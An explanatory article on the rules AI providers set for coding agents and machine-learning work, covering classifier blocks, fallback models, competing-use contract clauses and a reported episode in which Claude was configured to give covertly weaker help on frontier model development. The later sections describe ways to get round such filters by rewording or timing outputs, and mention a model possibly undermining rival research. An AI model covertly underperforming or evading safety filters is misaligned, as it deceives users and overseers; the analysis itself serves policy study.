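# Rules that AI providers set for coding agents and machine-learning research by developers

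## The layers of rules between a developer and a model

AI providers are companies that sell access to AI models, most often language models, which take in text and produce text or computer code. Anthropic sells the Claude models, OpenAI the GPT models and Google the Gemini models, and all of them set conditions on use. Some conditions prohibit plainly criminal uses, such as writing malware. Others apply to ordinary technical work, such as testing software for security holes, connecting a homemade coding tool to a model, or using an existing AI model to help build a new one.

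These conditions most affect application developers, the people and firms that build software on a provider's model. Their programs send requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software communicate with another. Providers usually charge for API use by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of one. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it returned.

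### One request, from the terminal and back

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. A developer might open a terminal, a text window for typing commands, and tell the agent to "fix the bug in this training script." A training script is a program that adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) until the model does its task well.

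The agent's model runs on the provider's servers, while the harness, the software that gives the model tools, files and a control loop, often runs on the developer's own machine. The harness combines the developer's sentence with its standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model through the API. The model has no direct access to the script, so it replies with an instruction to open the file. The harness opens the file and sends back the contents, along with the conversation so far. The model then proposes an edit, and the harness applies it, runs the script and returns any error message to the model for another try.

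A one-line instruction can therefore turn into dozens of API requests, and the later ones may include whole files that the developer never looked at. A provider can check every one of those requests.

### Which tools and customers may connect

The harness has to present a credential before the model receives any input. Claude Code accepts an API key, a secret string that ties each request to an account that pays by the token. It also accepts a login from a subscription, which has a monthly price and usage limits. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page in the Claude Code documentation reserves subscription logins for ordinary use of Claude Code and the company's other native applications. Firms that build their own products on Claude should use API keys. They may not offer a Claude login inside their software or route customers' requests through a subscription.

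So the same request to fix the training script, sent to the same model, can be within the rules in Claude Code but against them in another company's harness that uses the same subscription login.

Anthropic also restricts access by location. It lists the countries and regions where it offers its services, and customers may not pass access on to people elsewhere.

### The contract and the usage policy

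The credential also determines which contract applies. Free, Pro and Max subscribers to Claude use Claude Code under Anthropic's consumer terms, while Team, Enterprise and API customers use it under the commercial terms. A company that uses Claude through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock keeps its existing commercial agreement.

Contracts of this kind often contain a competing-use clause, which forbids customers from using the service to build models or products that compete with the provider's. If the broken training script is for a rival model, asking for the fix may breach the contract. The service might not block the request, because the provider enforces the clause only when it learns of the conduct and decides to act.

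The usage policy lists the uses that a provider forbids or allows only under certain conditions, and the terms of service bind customers to it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, whether through an app, the API, a cloud provider or another firm's software. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, lists the current version as effective November 12, 2026. The policy's prohibitions include malware, attacks on computer systems without the owner's authorization, and using Claude's outputs to train an AI model without Anthropic's permission. The last of these is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

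Much depends on what the developer's script is for. Fixing a program that trains a spam filter on a company's own emails doesn't break the rule on outputs. If the same program trains a model on thousands of saved Claude answers, fixing it serves a prohibited use, even though the bug and the fix may be identical. The policy also makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, including when an agent probes someone else's server without being told to.

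### Classifier blocks and refusals by the model

A safety classifier is an automated check that reads requests and responses and blocks those it assigns to a restricted category. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model's classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. They run alongside the model, and the developer does not exchange messages with them.

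According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and material from connected services. A prompt such as "Fix the bug in this training script" is harmless on its face, but the harness may then open the script and a second file that it imports. A block can come at this point, several steps after the developer's last input.

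Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for API customers, lists four named categories of block: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to make a model reproduce its internal reasoning. A fifth category collects other areas of the usage policy. The one closest to a training script is frontier model development, meaning work on building the most capable language models. Anthropic's help page gives three examples of what this filter should catch:

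- infrastructure for distributed training, which spreads one training run across many machines
- the design of chips for machine learning
- kernels, the low-level routines that run on such chips, for certain non-standard hardware

A script that trains a small image model on one graphics card is much further from that list than one that coordinates thousands of processors. The boundary is not exact, and Anthropic warns that benign machine-learning work can also set off the filter. Blocking a permitted request by mistake is called a false positive. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic introduced limits on frontier model development in June 2026, it did not show users when the limits applied, but reversed that choice after criticism.

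Some false positives occur because much advanced technical work is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A program that demonstrates a security flaw helps both the person repairing the system and the person breaking into it, and a classifier may have little in the text of a request to tell them apart. Anthropic said at the June launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people drafting letters and analyzing spreadsheets, so it is a poor guide to the rate for a specialist. According to the help page, users should expect high rates for offensive security work.

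A model can still refuse a request that gets past the classifiers. Providers train models to decline some tasks, and the refusal appears as text in the model's reply. A classifier block and a model refusal can seem much the same to a developer, since the task is left undone either way, but they come from different sources and a program can respond to them differently.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* sets out the technical difference. A classifier block arrives with a machine-readable marker, a "stop reason" whose value is "refusal", usually together with the category of the block. A harness can test for that marker in a line of code. The model's own refusal arrives as standard text, in the same form as any other answer, so a harness would have to interpret the prose to know that the model had said no. A classifier can also cut off an answer halfway, in which case Anthropic tells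 developers to discard the fragment. (Requests that fail the API's input or copyright checks come back as error codes.)

When a model refuses a request, the developer can explain, for example, that the server under test is their own, and the model may reconsider. The model may also decline one part of a task and finish the rest. If a classifier blocks the request instead, resending it to the same model usually produces another block. Anthropic advises developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the block, clear the conversation, or try a different model.

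The result of an automated check does not settle whether the developer broke a rule. Under Anthropic's usage policy, a block "does not by itself indicate a violation." A request can also pass every automated check and still breach the competing-use clause, because a classifier has to infer the request's purpose from its text.

### Fable, Mythos and Opus

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch announcement of November 9, describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is the general release and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos has the relevant safeguards relaxed, and Anthropic offers it only to organizations and researchers that pass one of its verification programs. Under this arrangement, called vetted access, a provider sets looser limits for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

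In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of security teams and makers of critical software. Two months later it released Fable 5 to the public, arguing that its classifiers had become good enough to hold back the dangerous abilities. Both 5.2 models cost the same per token, but customers have to complete paperwork to get Mythos.

The filters reduce ability more on some tasks than on others. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page gives scores for both versions on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents. Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The two should perform alike on work far from security and biology. Anthropic gives only the Mythos scores for its cybersecurity and protein-design tests.

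Opus is a separate line of models, less capable than Fable. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page recommends it for most everyday coding. Older Opus models are also used for fallback, where a less capable model answers a blocked request. When a classifier blocks a Fable request about frontier model development or biology, Opus 5 can answer instead. For offensive security, the fallback model is the older Opus 4.8. Opus models have their own safeguards, so the fallback model may also decline.

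In Claude Code this switch happens automatically unless the user turns it off, and a notice names the model that answered. The developer with the broken training script would probably still get a fix, but from a weaker model. Requests to extract the model's reasoning have no fallback and stop.

### Suspension of the account

The restrictions so far apply to a request or a way of connecting, but providers can also act against the customer. If Anthropic suspects a breach of its usage policy, it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. It reserves the right to enforce its rules on logins and credentials without prior notice. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) state that people who break the rules or get around safeguards may lose access, though they can appeal if they think OpenAI has made a mistake.

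A suspension is broader than a block because it stops harmless requests along with suspect ones, and rewording the prompt won't help. Under its commercial terms dated June 17, 2025, which ConductAtlas reproduces, Anthropic accepts no liability for a customer's losses from a service suspension, including lost data and profits.

### From provider to tool company to end user

Many developers never deal with a model provider directly. Anthropic (2025) said that its models power many of the leading coding agents, and other companies make and sell a number of those agents. In a common arrangement, the tool company writes its own harness, pays Anthropic for API use and charges its customers for the finished product. The tool company has signed Anthropic's commercial terms, but a developer who asks the tool to fix a bug in a training script may have agreed only to the tool company's terms.

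Anthropic's prohibitions still apply to that developer, because its usage policy expressly covers the end users of products that integrate Claude. The tool company has good reason to repeat the prohibitions in its own terms and watch for breaches, since the requests arrive under its API key and a suspension could cut off all its customers at once. Anthropic's commercial terms also require the company to tell its users to check factual claims in the model's output, and forbid it from reselling the service without approval.

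Classifier blocks also reach the developer through the company that makes the coding tool, and that company decides what the developer sees. Fallback to another model is off by default on the API, so the company has to set it up. One tool may pass a blocked request to Opus and tell the developer, while another shows a blank response with no explanation.

A platform can instead host Claude Code itself. Anthropic then requires the platform to run the program unmodified, and each end user must sign in with their own credentials and pay under their own agreement. This shortens the chain, because every user has a direct relationship with Anthropic or with a cloud provider.

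Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists this change. An application that only uses a model to power its own features does not need approval.

Exceptions to a provider's rules are harder to pass on to a developer's customers than prohibitions are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the security filters for approved users, but by default they may use this access only for internal work. They need separate approval to serve customers, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, such as coding agents. A company that makes a coding agent and has relaxed filters for its own security team therefore can't extend them to its users, who would have to qualify separately.

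The tool company can remove the provider from the chain by building on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the provider's servers. The model's license still applies, and the model may still refuse a request because of its training, but the provider has no account to suspend and no classifier screening requests.

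## Contract clauses against building competing models and products

Some competing-use clauses cover any use of the service to compete with the provider, while others cover only the use of its outputs. The clauses also differ in whether they forbid customers from building rival models or rival products of every kind.

A ban on some uses of a service's outputs also limits how developers can use a coding agent, because everything the agent returns is an output, including the code it writes. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its contract with businesses and developers, forbids customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. A developer who has Codex write the training script for a rival model is using output for this purpose, even if the training data contains no text from an OpenAI model.

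OpenAI's and Google's clauses cover only competing models. In April 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred customers from using the services to develop models that compete with them, naming the Gemini API and Google AI Studio as examples. ConductAtlas still listed that ban in May 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are broader. They cover any competing product or service, so a customer can breach them without training a model.

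Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, passes developers' requests to models from several suppliers. Anysphere's *Acceptable Use Policy* protects both Anysphere and those suppliers from competition. A developer who uses one supplier's model in Cursor could therefore breach the policy by building a rival to another supplier's model. Each supplier's own policy also applies whenever the developer uses its model.

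| Document | Version | Restricted conduct | What the customer may not build | Exceptions in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer terms | October 8, 2025 | Use of the service | Any competing product or service, "including" any machine-learning model | None |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | June 17, 2025 | Use of the service | Any competing product or service, including competing AI models | Anthropic's express approval |
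| OpenAI, Services Agreement | May 2025 | Use of outputs | Competing AI models | Classifiers and embeddings kept in-house; fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models |
| OpenAI, usage policies | November 20, 2026 | Use of models or outputs to supply training material or signals | Models intended to replace OpenAI's models or services | Uses that the customer's agreement permits |
| Google, Gemini API terms | Text as of April 2025 | Use of the service | Models that compete with the services | None |
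| Anysphere, policy for Cursor | Undated | Use of the service or its suggestions | Models and related AI services that compete with Anysphere or its suppliers | None |

None of these clauses defines when a product competes.

OpenAI's exceptions are the most specific. Customers may use outputs to develop models that mainly categorize, classify or organize data, as long as they don't distribute those models or sell access to them. These models include embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) already included this exception. Customers may also fine-tune models (train them further on a smaller set of examples) through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to individuals, also forbid using output to develop competing models.

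OpenAI's usage policies that took effect in November 2026 give more detail on how a customer might contribute to a rival model. They forbid using OpenAI's models to write training tasks, scoring rubrics or reinforcement-learning environments, which are programs where a model practices tasks and earns rewards. Customers also may not use them to rank a rival model's answers or filter its training data if the results feed into training. The rule applies even if the customer does this work for someone else and never trains the model. Within these limits, customers may still use OpenAI's models for research, software development, benchmarking and product development.

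OpenAI describes the new text as a clarification of existing restrictions. It may not yet apply to some business customers, because the May 2025 agreement binds each customer to the policies in force when its contract, latest order or latest renewal took effect. The agreement also prevails over the usage policies if the two conflict, which protects the exceptions. ConductAtlas lists a newer version of the agreement, effective January 1, 2026.

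### Anthropic's consumer terms and the training of any model

Anthropic's consumer terms forbid individual subscribers to develop competing products or services, "including to develop or train any" AI or machine-learning model. Read literally, this wording counts training any model as competing with Anthropic, so a biology student with a Pro subscription would breach the terms by asking Claude Code for a program that learns to tell two species of beetle apart.

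On a narrower reading, the student has done nothing wrong. The word "including" usually introduces examples of what came before it, so the sentence would forbid training a model only when the model is itself a competing product.

The wording also gives some support to the literal reading. The clause in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) was the same except that Anthropic has since added reselling the services to the list after "including." Reselling is not a way of developing a product, so at least one item in the list is not an example of what precedes it. The commercial terms also refer to training "competing AI models," which suggests that Anthropic could have written the same limit into the consumer terms.

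Anthropic's public guidance mostly follows the narrower reading. The company allows customers to use outputs to train models that don't compete with its own, according to its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* The permitted examples it lists are tools for sentiment analysis, content categorization, summarization, information extraction, semantic search and anomaly detection. It prohibits using outputs to train general-purpose chatbots or models designed for open-ended text generation.

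The page is not fully consistent, however. Its opening paragraph bars customers from using the services to train or develop AI models without written permission, whether or not the models compete. The list of prohibited uses also includes "using Outputs as training targets for models." A common way to build a sentiment classifier with Claude is to have it label a few thousand product reviews and then train a small model to reproduce the labels. Those labels are training targets, so the page seems to permit sentiment classifiers while prohibiting a common way to build them.

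Most of the page is about using outputs as training data. It does not directly address a subscriber who, like the student with the beetles, has Claude Code write the training program but uses only their own data. It would be strange for Anthropic to allow a classifier trained on Claude's answers but forbid one that Claude only helped to program.

A help page also carries less weight than a contract. The commercial terms list several documents as part of the agreement, such as the usage policy and the data processing addendum, but not the help page. It would still be awkward for Anthropic to pursue a subscriber for work that its own guidance permits. Under California law, which governed the 2024 consumer terms, courts interpret any remaining uncertainty against the party that wrote the contract. The commercial terms exclude that rule by treating neither party as the drafter.

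A court would probably adopt the narrower reading. A company that wants more certainty can have its staff do machine-learning work through the API or a business plan, where the clause refers only to competing models. The usage policy's separate rule on training with outputs would still apply.

### Four cases

The fraud detector is the easiest case. Suppose a developer at a bank asks a coding agent to write a program that learns from the bank's own records to flag suspicious card payments. The resulting model sorts transactions and can't hold a conversation or write code, so it doesn't compete with Claude, GPT or Gemini. Only the literal reading of Anthropic's consumer terms would forbid it, and Anthropic lists anomaly detection as a permitted use.

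The bank could probably also sell the detector to other banks. OpenAI's exception for classifiers that customers keep in-house would then no longer apply, but the bank needs that exception only if the detector competes with something OpenAI sells.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model with a coding agent is harder to judge. Suppose a software company has an agent write the code that trains an open-weight language model on old customer-support conversations, so that the model can answer customers in free text. This model arguably belongs with the models for open-ended text generation that Anthropic prohibits, even though it is not a general-purpose chatbot. If the company trained the same model only to pull order numbers out of emails, it would fit the permitted category of information extraction.

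Whether OpenAI's usage policies allow the model depends largely on why the company wants it. If the company has been paying OpenAI to answer support questions and wants to stop, the new model is a substitute in the ordinary sense. The exception for fine-tuning doesn't help, because it covers only models that OpenAI offers for fine-tuning. The November 2026 rule focuses on training material and feedback and does not mention the code that runs the training. But that code is still output under the Services Agreement, so the company would have to argue that an in-house support model does not compete with OpenAI. If the company used Cursor, it would have to make the same argument about each of Anysphere's model suppliers.

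In the third case, a startup has Claude Code or Codex write a harness, connects it to a model through an API and sells the result as a coding agent. Google's clause and both of OpenAI's do not apply, because the startup trains no model. Anysphere's policy would prohibit the product if the startup wrote it in Cursor, because the product would be an AI service that competes with Cursor.

Anthropic's position is less clear. The company sells Claude Code, so another firm's coding agent looks like a competing product under both the consumer and the commercial terms. Yet the commercial terms permit customers to use Claude to power products for their own users, and many of the leading coding agents run on Claude. Anthropic can make exceptions, but the words "except as expressly approved by Anthropic" come directly after the ban on resale, and it is unclear whether they apply only to that ban or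 to the whole clause. A large coding-tool company can negotiate written permission, while a startup that has only accepted the standard terms has to rely on Anthropic's tolerance.

The last case is a product that starts competing with Anthropic only after its development has begun. Suppose a company builds contract-review software on Claude while Anthropic sells nothing for lawyers, and Anthropic later launches a contract-review product. The commercial terms forbid customers from accessing the services to build a competing product, and after the launch, the company's engineers do that each time they use Claude to improve the software.

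This clause therefore covers more as Anthropic's product range grows. Anthropic has to give customers 30 days' notice before most changes to the terms take effect, but launching a new product does not change the terms. The software company could reply that the clause restricts only building software, not running finished software for existing customers. That argument would protect the current version better than the next one, which the company would still have to build.

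The same company would be safer with OpenAI or Google, as long as it did not train its own model. If its engineers wrote the software in Cursor, it could face the same problem under Anysphere's policy, because the software might count as a competing AI service if any of the suppliers launched a similar product.

### Klyman's 2024 survey

Clauses against building competing models and products were already common in early 2024. For *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman collected the policies of 30 companies and research groups that develop large AI models and recorded every distinct use they prohibited. The paper lists 127 restrictions and shows which developers had adopted each. Anthropic's policy contained the most, with 69, while Cohere's and OpenAI's contained 46 each.

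Six developers, including Anthropic and Meta, explicitly banned training other models on their models' outputs. Another 16, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, prohibited using their models to build a competing service. Klyman found neither kind of ban in the remaining eight policies, including those of Mistral and Stability AI.

These counts understate how common the clauses were, because Klyman examined acceptable use policies but not every related contract. For example, Klyman listed Anthropic among the companies that banned training on outputs, but by then Anthropic's consumer terms of February 2024 also forbade developing competing products.

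The survey also lists models released without an acceptable use policy, including Microsoft's Phi-2 and xAI's Grok-1. Both are open-weight models under standard permissive licenses, which covered the downloadable models but not the companies' paid services.

Klyman found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. Differences between policies also created a problem for companies that distribute several developers' models. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on whether to prohibit a use in fewer than 60% of the 127 uses Klyman compared. A distributor could enforce several different policies or apply the strictest rule on each point to everyone. Anysphere's policy for Cursor leaves much of that work to users, who must follow the rules of whichever supplier's model they are using.

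The clauses have become more precise since 2024. Anthropic now publishes examples of models that customers may train, and OpenAI lists specific ways of contributing to a rival model. Anthropic also now enforces its rules partly through software filters on frontier model development. OpenAI's usage policies include a dated record of changes, but not the number of customers the company has penalized for building competing models.

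### What a provider could win in court

Anthropic can suspend an account without going to court if it reasonably believes that a commercial customer or one of its users has broken the competing-use clause.

A provider's own terms limit how it can seek compensation and how much it can recover. Anthropic's commercial terms send most disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. They also exclude claims for lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer spent $50,000 on Claude in a year and used it to build a successful rival, Anthropic could normally recover no more than $50,000, however much business it lost. The cap doesn't apply to the customer's duty to cover certain third-party claims against Anthropic.

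OpenAI's May 2025 agreement puts the company in a somewhat stronger position because it allows claims for lost profits when a customer violates the restrictions, which include the competing-use clause. The agreement still caps total liability at 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence and willful misconduct. A customer who knew the rule and secretly built a rival might be liable for willful misconduct.

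Individual subscribers have less contractual protection than businesses. Anthropic's consumer terms require subscribers to compensate the company for losses from a breach, with no upper limit. Anthropic limits its own liability to $100 or six months of the subscriber's payments, whichever is greater.

An injunction, a court order to stop the conduct, may be more useful to a provider than damages. Both companies' business terms allow for one despite the arbitration clauses. In the 2024 version of Anthropic's consumer terms, subscribers agreed that a breach would cause irreparable harm and that the company need not prove actual damage. Judges can still decide for themselves whether an injunction is justified.

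Copyright gives providers little help. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a work needs a human author to qualify for US copyright. Text or code that a model produces with little human contribution may therefore belong to no one. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign customers whatever rights they have in the outputs, although Anthropic does so only if customers comply with its terms.

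In a 2026 Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's help page, some programmers argued that Anthropic can't tell customers what to do with outputs they own. Others replied that the restriction comes from the contract and has nothing to do with ownership. The second group has the better argument, since a person can own something and still promise not to use it in a certain way.

These clauses bind only the people who agree to them. If a developer publishes code written by Claude, someone who has no contract with Anthropic can train a model on it without breaching one. The developer could be liable for supporting a third party's attempt to build a rival, though it is unclear from the terms whether ordinary publication counts as support.

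US copyright law can also override contract claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, but courts disagree about which claims qualify. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court upheld a license that restricted the use of telephone listings, even though copyright did not protect the listings. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected X's attempt to use its terms of service against a company that copied and sold public posts. A provider suing a customer over outputs would rely on *ProCD*, and the customer would rely on *X Corp.*

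In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford concluded that many AI terms of use may be unenforceable, because copyright does not protect model outputs and mostly does not protect model parameters. They expected clauses against competition to be harder to enforce than clauses against harmful uses. At the time, they knew of no model developer that had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or an injunction.

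Klyman raised similar doubts about the licenses of open-weight models, but expected most companies to comply with them anyway to avoid legal risk. Most companies probably comply with competing-use clauses for the same reason. A bank's lawyers, for example, are unlikely to approve a project that violates such a clause, even if a court might not enforce it.

Customers can also raise competition law as a defense. California law governs Anthropic's commercial terms for customers outside Europe, and it generally voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful business. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), however, the California Supreme Court held that judges should weigh the harm to competition from restraints between businesses against the benefits.

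Under that test, a narrow ban on copying a model through its outputs would be easier to defend than a ban on every product that competes with one of Anthropic's. The provider's market power would also matter. A customer who can switch to another company's model has a weaker complaint than one with no good alternative, but switching may not help if all the leading providers impose similar clauses.

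A customer who persuaded a court to strike down the competing-use clause could still lose access. Anthropic can end its standard commercial contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and US law rarely forces a company to do business with a rival. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer might keep access until the contract expired, because OpenAI can terminate during a paid term only for specific causes, such as a serious breach that the customer fails to fix within 30 days.

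## Filters on frontier model development

A competing-use clause is hard to enforce against a developer who trains a rival model in secret. In June 2026 Anthropic began enforcing its clause with software as well, releasing Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that detect requests about frontier model development and limit Claude's help with them.

### The hidden safeguards of June 9

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic listed three areas in which classifiers would redirect requests to the older Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The company promised to tell users every time this happened.

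A fourth area appeared only in the model's system card, the document in which an AI company reports a model's test results and safety measures. This one ran to 319 pages. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced the passage the next day, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), and credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. Anthropic wrote that it had limited Claude's effectiveness on frontier model development and gave three examples:

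- pretraining pipelines, the software that runs the first and largest stage of a language model's training
- infrastructure for distributed training
- the design of accelerators, chips made for machine learning

Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, and the user would get no notice. Anthropic named three methods it might use to make the answers less effective. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees. Steering vectors are numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations as it runs, to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of parameters, often extra ones that the provider can switch on for particular requests.

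If a developer had asked a coding agent to speed up the code that moves data between thousands of processors during a training run, the agent would probably have returned working code that was slower than the best Fable 5 could write. Anthropic said Claude would still respond helpfully and that it expected little other change in behavior. The passage did not mention inserting errors, although critics soon called the policy sabotage.

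Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations would have depended on their share of all traffic, which Anthropic did not publish. Around 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, but only about 1% if they were big customers who sent 3% of it.

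### A day of protest

Researchers complained within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as open-source researchers who usually don't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

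Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, criticized Anthropic in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026). He accepted that the company had the right to restrict its models and found the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology consistent, if frustrating. But he wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier for AI research too.

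Some criticism overstated the policy's scope. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that Claude would now turn "a bit dumb" when researchers used AI to study Alzheimer's disease. The hidden safeguards targeted the building of large language models. An Alzheimer's researcher was much more likely to encounter the visible biology filter, which at launch sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

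Anthropic backed down on June 10, the day after the launch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quoted a spokesperson as saying that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week. API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the spokesperson said, and apologized.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer explanation from Anthropic's developer account on X. The account said that a hidden safeguard was ready sooner because users can probe a visible one, so Anthropic needs more time to make it robust. The hidden safeguard could also be narrower, with very few false positives. The account warned that the visible version would make more mistakes until Anthropic had improved the classifiers.

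The spokesperson also gave a reason that does not appear in Section 1.5 of the system card, which describes the safeguards. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimize their own chips. Contract terms such as a competing-use clause do little to stop users who already evade Anthropic's regional restrictions and can open another account if Anthropic closes the first.

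Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the notices but thought dropping the whole category would be much better. Lambert credited Anthropic with acting quickly but said the change did not fully repair the broken trust. Soon after the visible filter came into use, a US government order took Fable 5 offline from June 12 to July 1.

### How Anthropic rewrote the system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 now opens with a list of corrections. The June 11 entry states that an earlier version described different safeguards, but it does not give the old wording. The main changes are in Section 1.5.

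| | Text of June 9 | Text of June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answers a flagged request | Fable 5, made less effective | The latest Opus model, at the time Opus 4.8 |
| Notice | None | App users learn which model answered; API customers get a reason for the refusal |
| Method | Prompt modification, steering vectors or fine-tuning, given as examples | A classifier that blocks the request |
| Examples of restricted work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design | The same |
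| Work that should be unaffected | The vast majority of coding | The vast majority of AI development and research |
| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations | No estimate |

Anthropic had good reason to delete the estimate, which described a filter it was abandoning, but it did not provide a new estimate. It also changed its reassurance to users. The original promise was easy to keep because most coding has nothing to do with building AI. Anthropic made the new, more demanding promise while predicting more false positives.

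The revised text also omits the June 9 sentence about motive, in which Anthropic linked the safeguards to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development." It keeps the more general concern that Claude could speed up other developers whose safety measures might be weaker.

In a separate section, Anthropic considers whether Claude might undermine research at other AI companies for reasons of its own. Anthropic says the filter helps limit this risk by giving rivals less reason to use Fable 5 for important research. This argument was awkward while the hidden safeguards were in place, because Anthropic had itself configured Claude to covertly give some other developers weaker help. Anthropic has since removed the section's footnote on the alignment of models with those safeguards as no longer relevant.

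Section 7.6 of the revised card, on model welfare, still discusses the hidden version. Anthropic is unsure whether its models have experiences, but it monitors them for signs of distress. Early prototypes of the safeguards made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly, and the model showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The company then tracked the problem through the model's behavior and through probes, which look for patterns linked to distress in its internal activity. By these measures, the model showed no more distress with the released version of the safeguards than without it.

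Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed it. The model raised several concerns, which the section doesn't specify, and Anthropic reports resolving the central ones before the launch. Mythos 5 prefers the visible fallback but still has some objections.

It is hard to know how much weight to give that preference. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is unusually skeptical of its self-reports and asks the company to check them against evidence from inside the model. Whatever one thinks about machine welfare, the prototypes are of practical interest because they show that trying to weaken a model at one kind of work can disrupt its reasoning. A developer using such a model would have had no way to distinguish that disruption from ordinary failure.

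### Arguments for and against a hidden filter

A visible filter shows an attacker which prompts have failed. Someone who wants Fable 5's help with restricted work can keep rewording a request until the fallback notice stops appearing, and a program can do this thousands of times. To keep up, the provider has to widen the filter to cover the rewordings, which also makes it catch more innocent requests.

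Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives this as the reason for Anthropic's original choice. He also quotes a researcher who said, probably half joking, that Fable 5 would help him study the inner workings of models if he kept mentioning safety and avoided the word "improve."

Without a notice, an attacker has to judge from the answer alone whether a filter affected it, and a mediocre answer may have nothing to do with the filter. A determined attacker could still learn a good deal, because much of the restricted work produces measurable results, such as how many milliseconds a kernel takes to run or how many tokens a training system processes per second. The attacker could describe one task in ten different ways, time the ten resulting programs and see which wording produced the fastest code. This is slower and more expensive than reading a notice, but a well-funded laboratory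 can afford it, and such laboratories are the users that Anthropic most wants to stop.

Ordinary users have less time to investigate. When a coding agent returns a slow training script, the cause may be a vague instruction or the limits of the model. If a hidden filter could also be the cause, the developer can't rule it out and doesn't know whether to rewrite the instruction or change models. The problem is worse with agents, since a weak early answer can affect the rest of the task. Anyone comparing Fable 5 with another model on machine-learning tasks would also have been measuring the filter's effects without knowing it.

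Users couldn't report mistakes made by the hidden version of the filter because they couldn't see them. Since June, developers have been able to send feedback from Claude Code, and API customers can file an appeal. Anthropic could have looked for errors in the hidden version without users' help, since it keeps all traffic on models of Fable's class for 30 days, partly to find false positives. But an employee who reads a saved request about distributed training may not be able to tell whether it came from a rival laboratory or a university course, which the sender could explain.

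Mowshowitz argues that the worry caused by a hidden filter does more harm than the filter itself. He writes that users suspecting interference in 3% of their queries is much worse than a visible switch to a weaker model in 0.3% of them. His numbers are illustrative, but he is right that a hidden filter affects everyone who thinks it might apply to them. People working near the boundary could not check whether the filter affected their work, and the published estimate of 0.03% did not help them find out.

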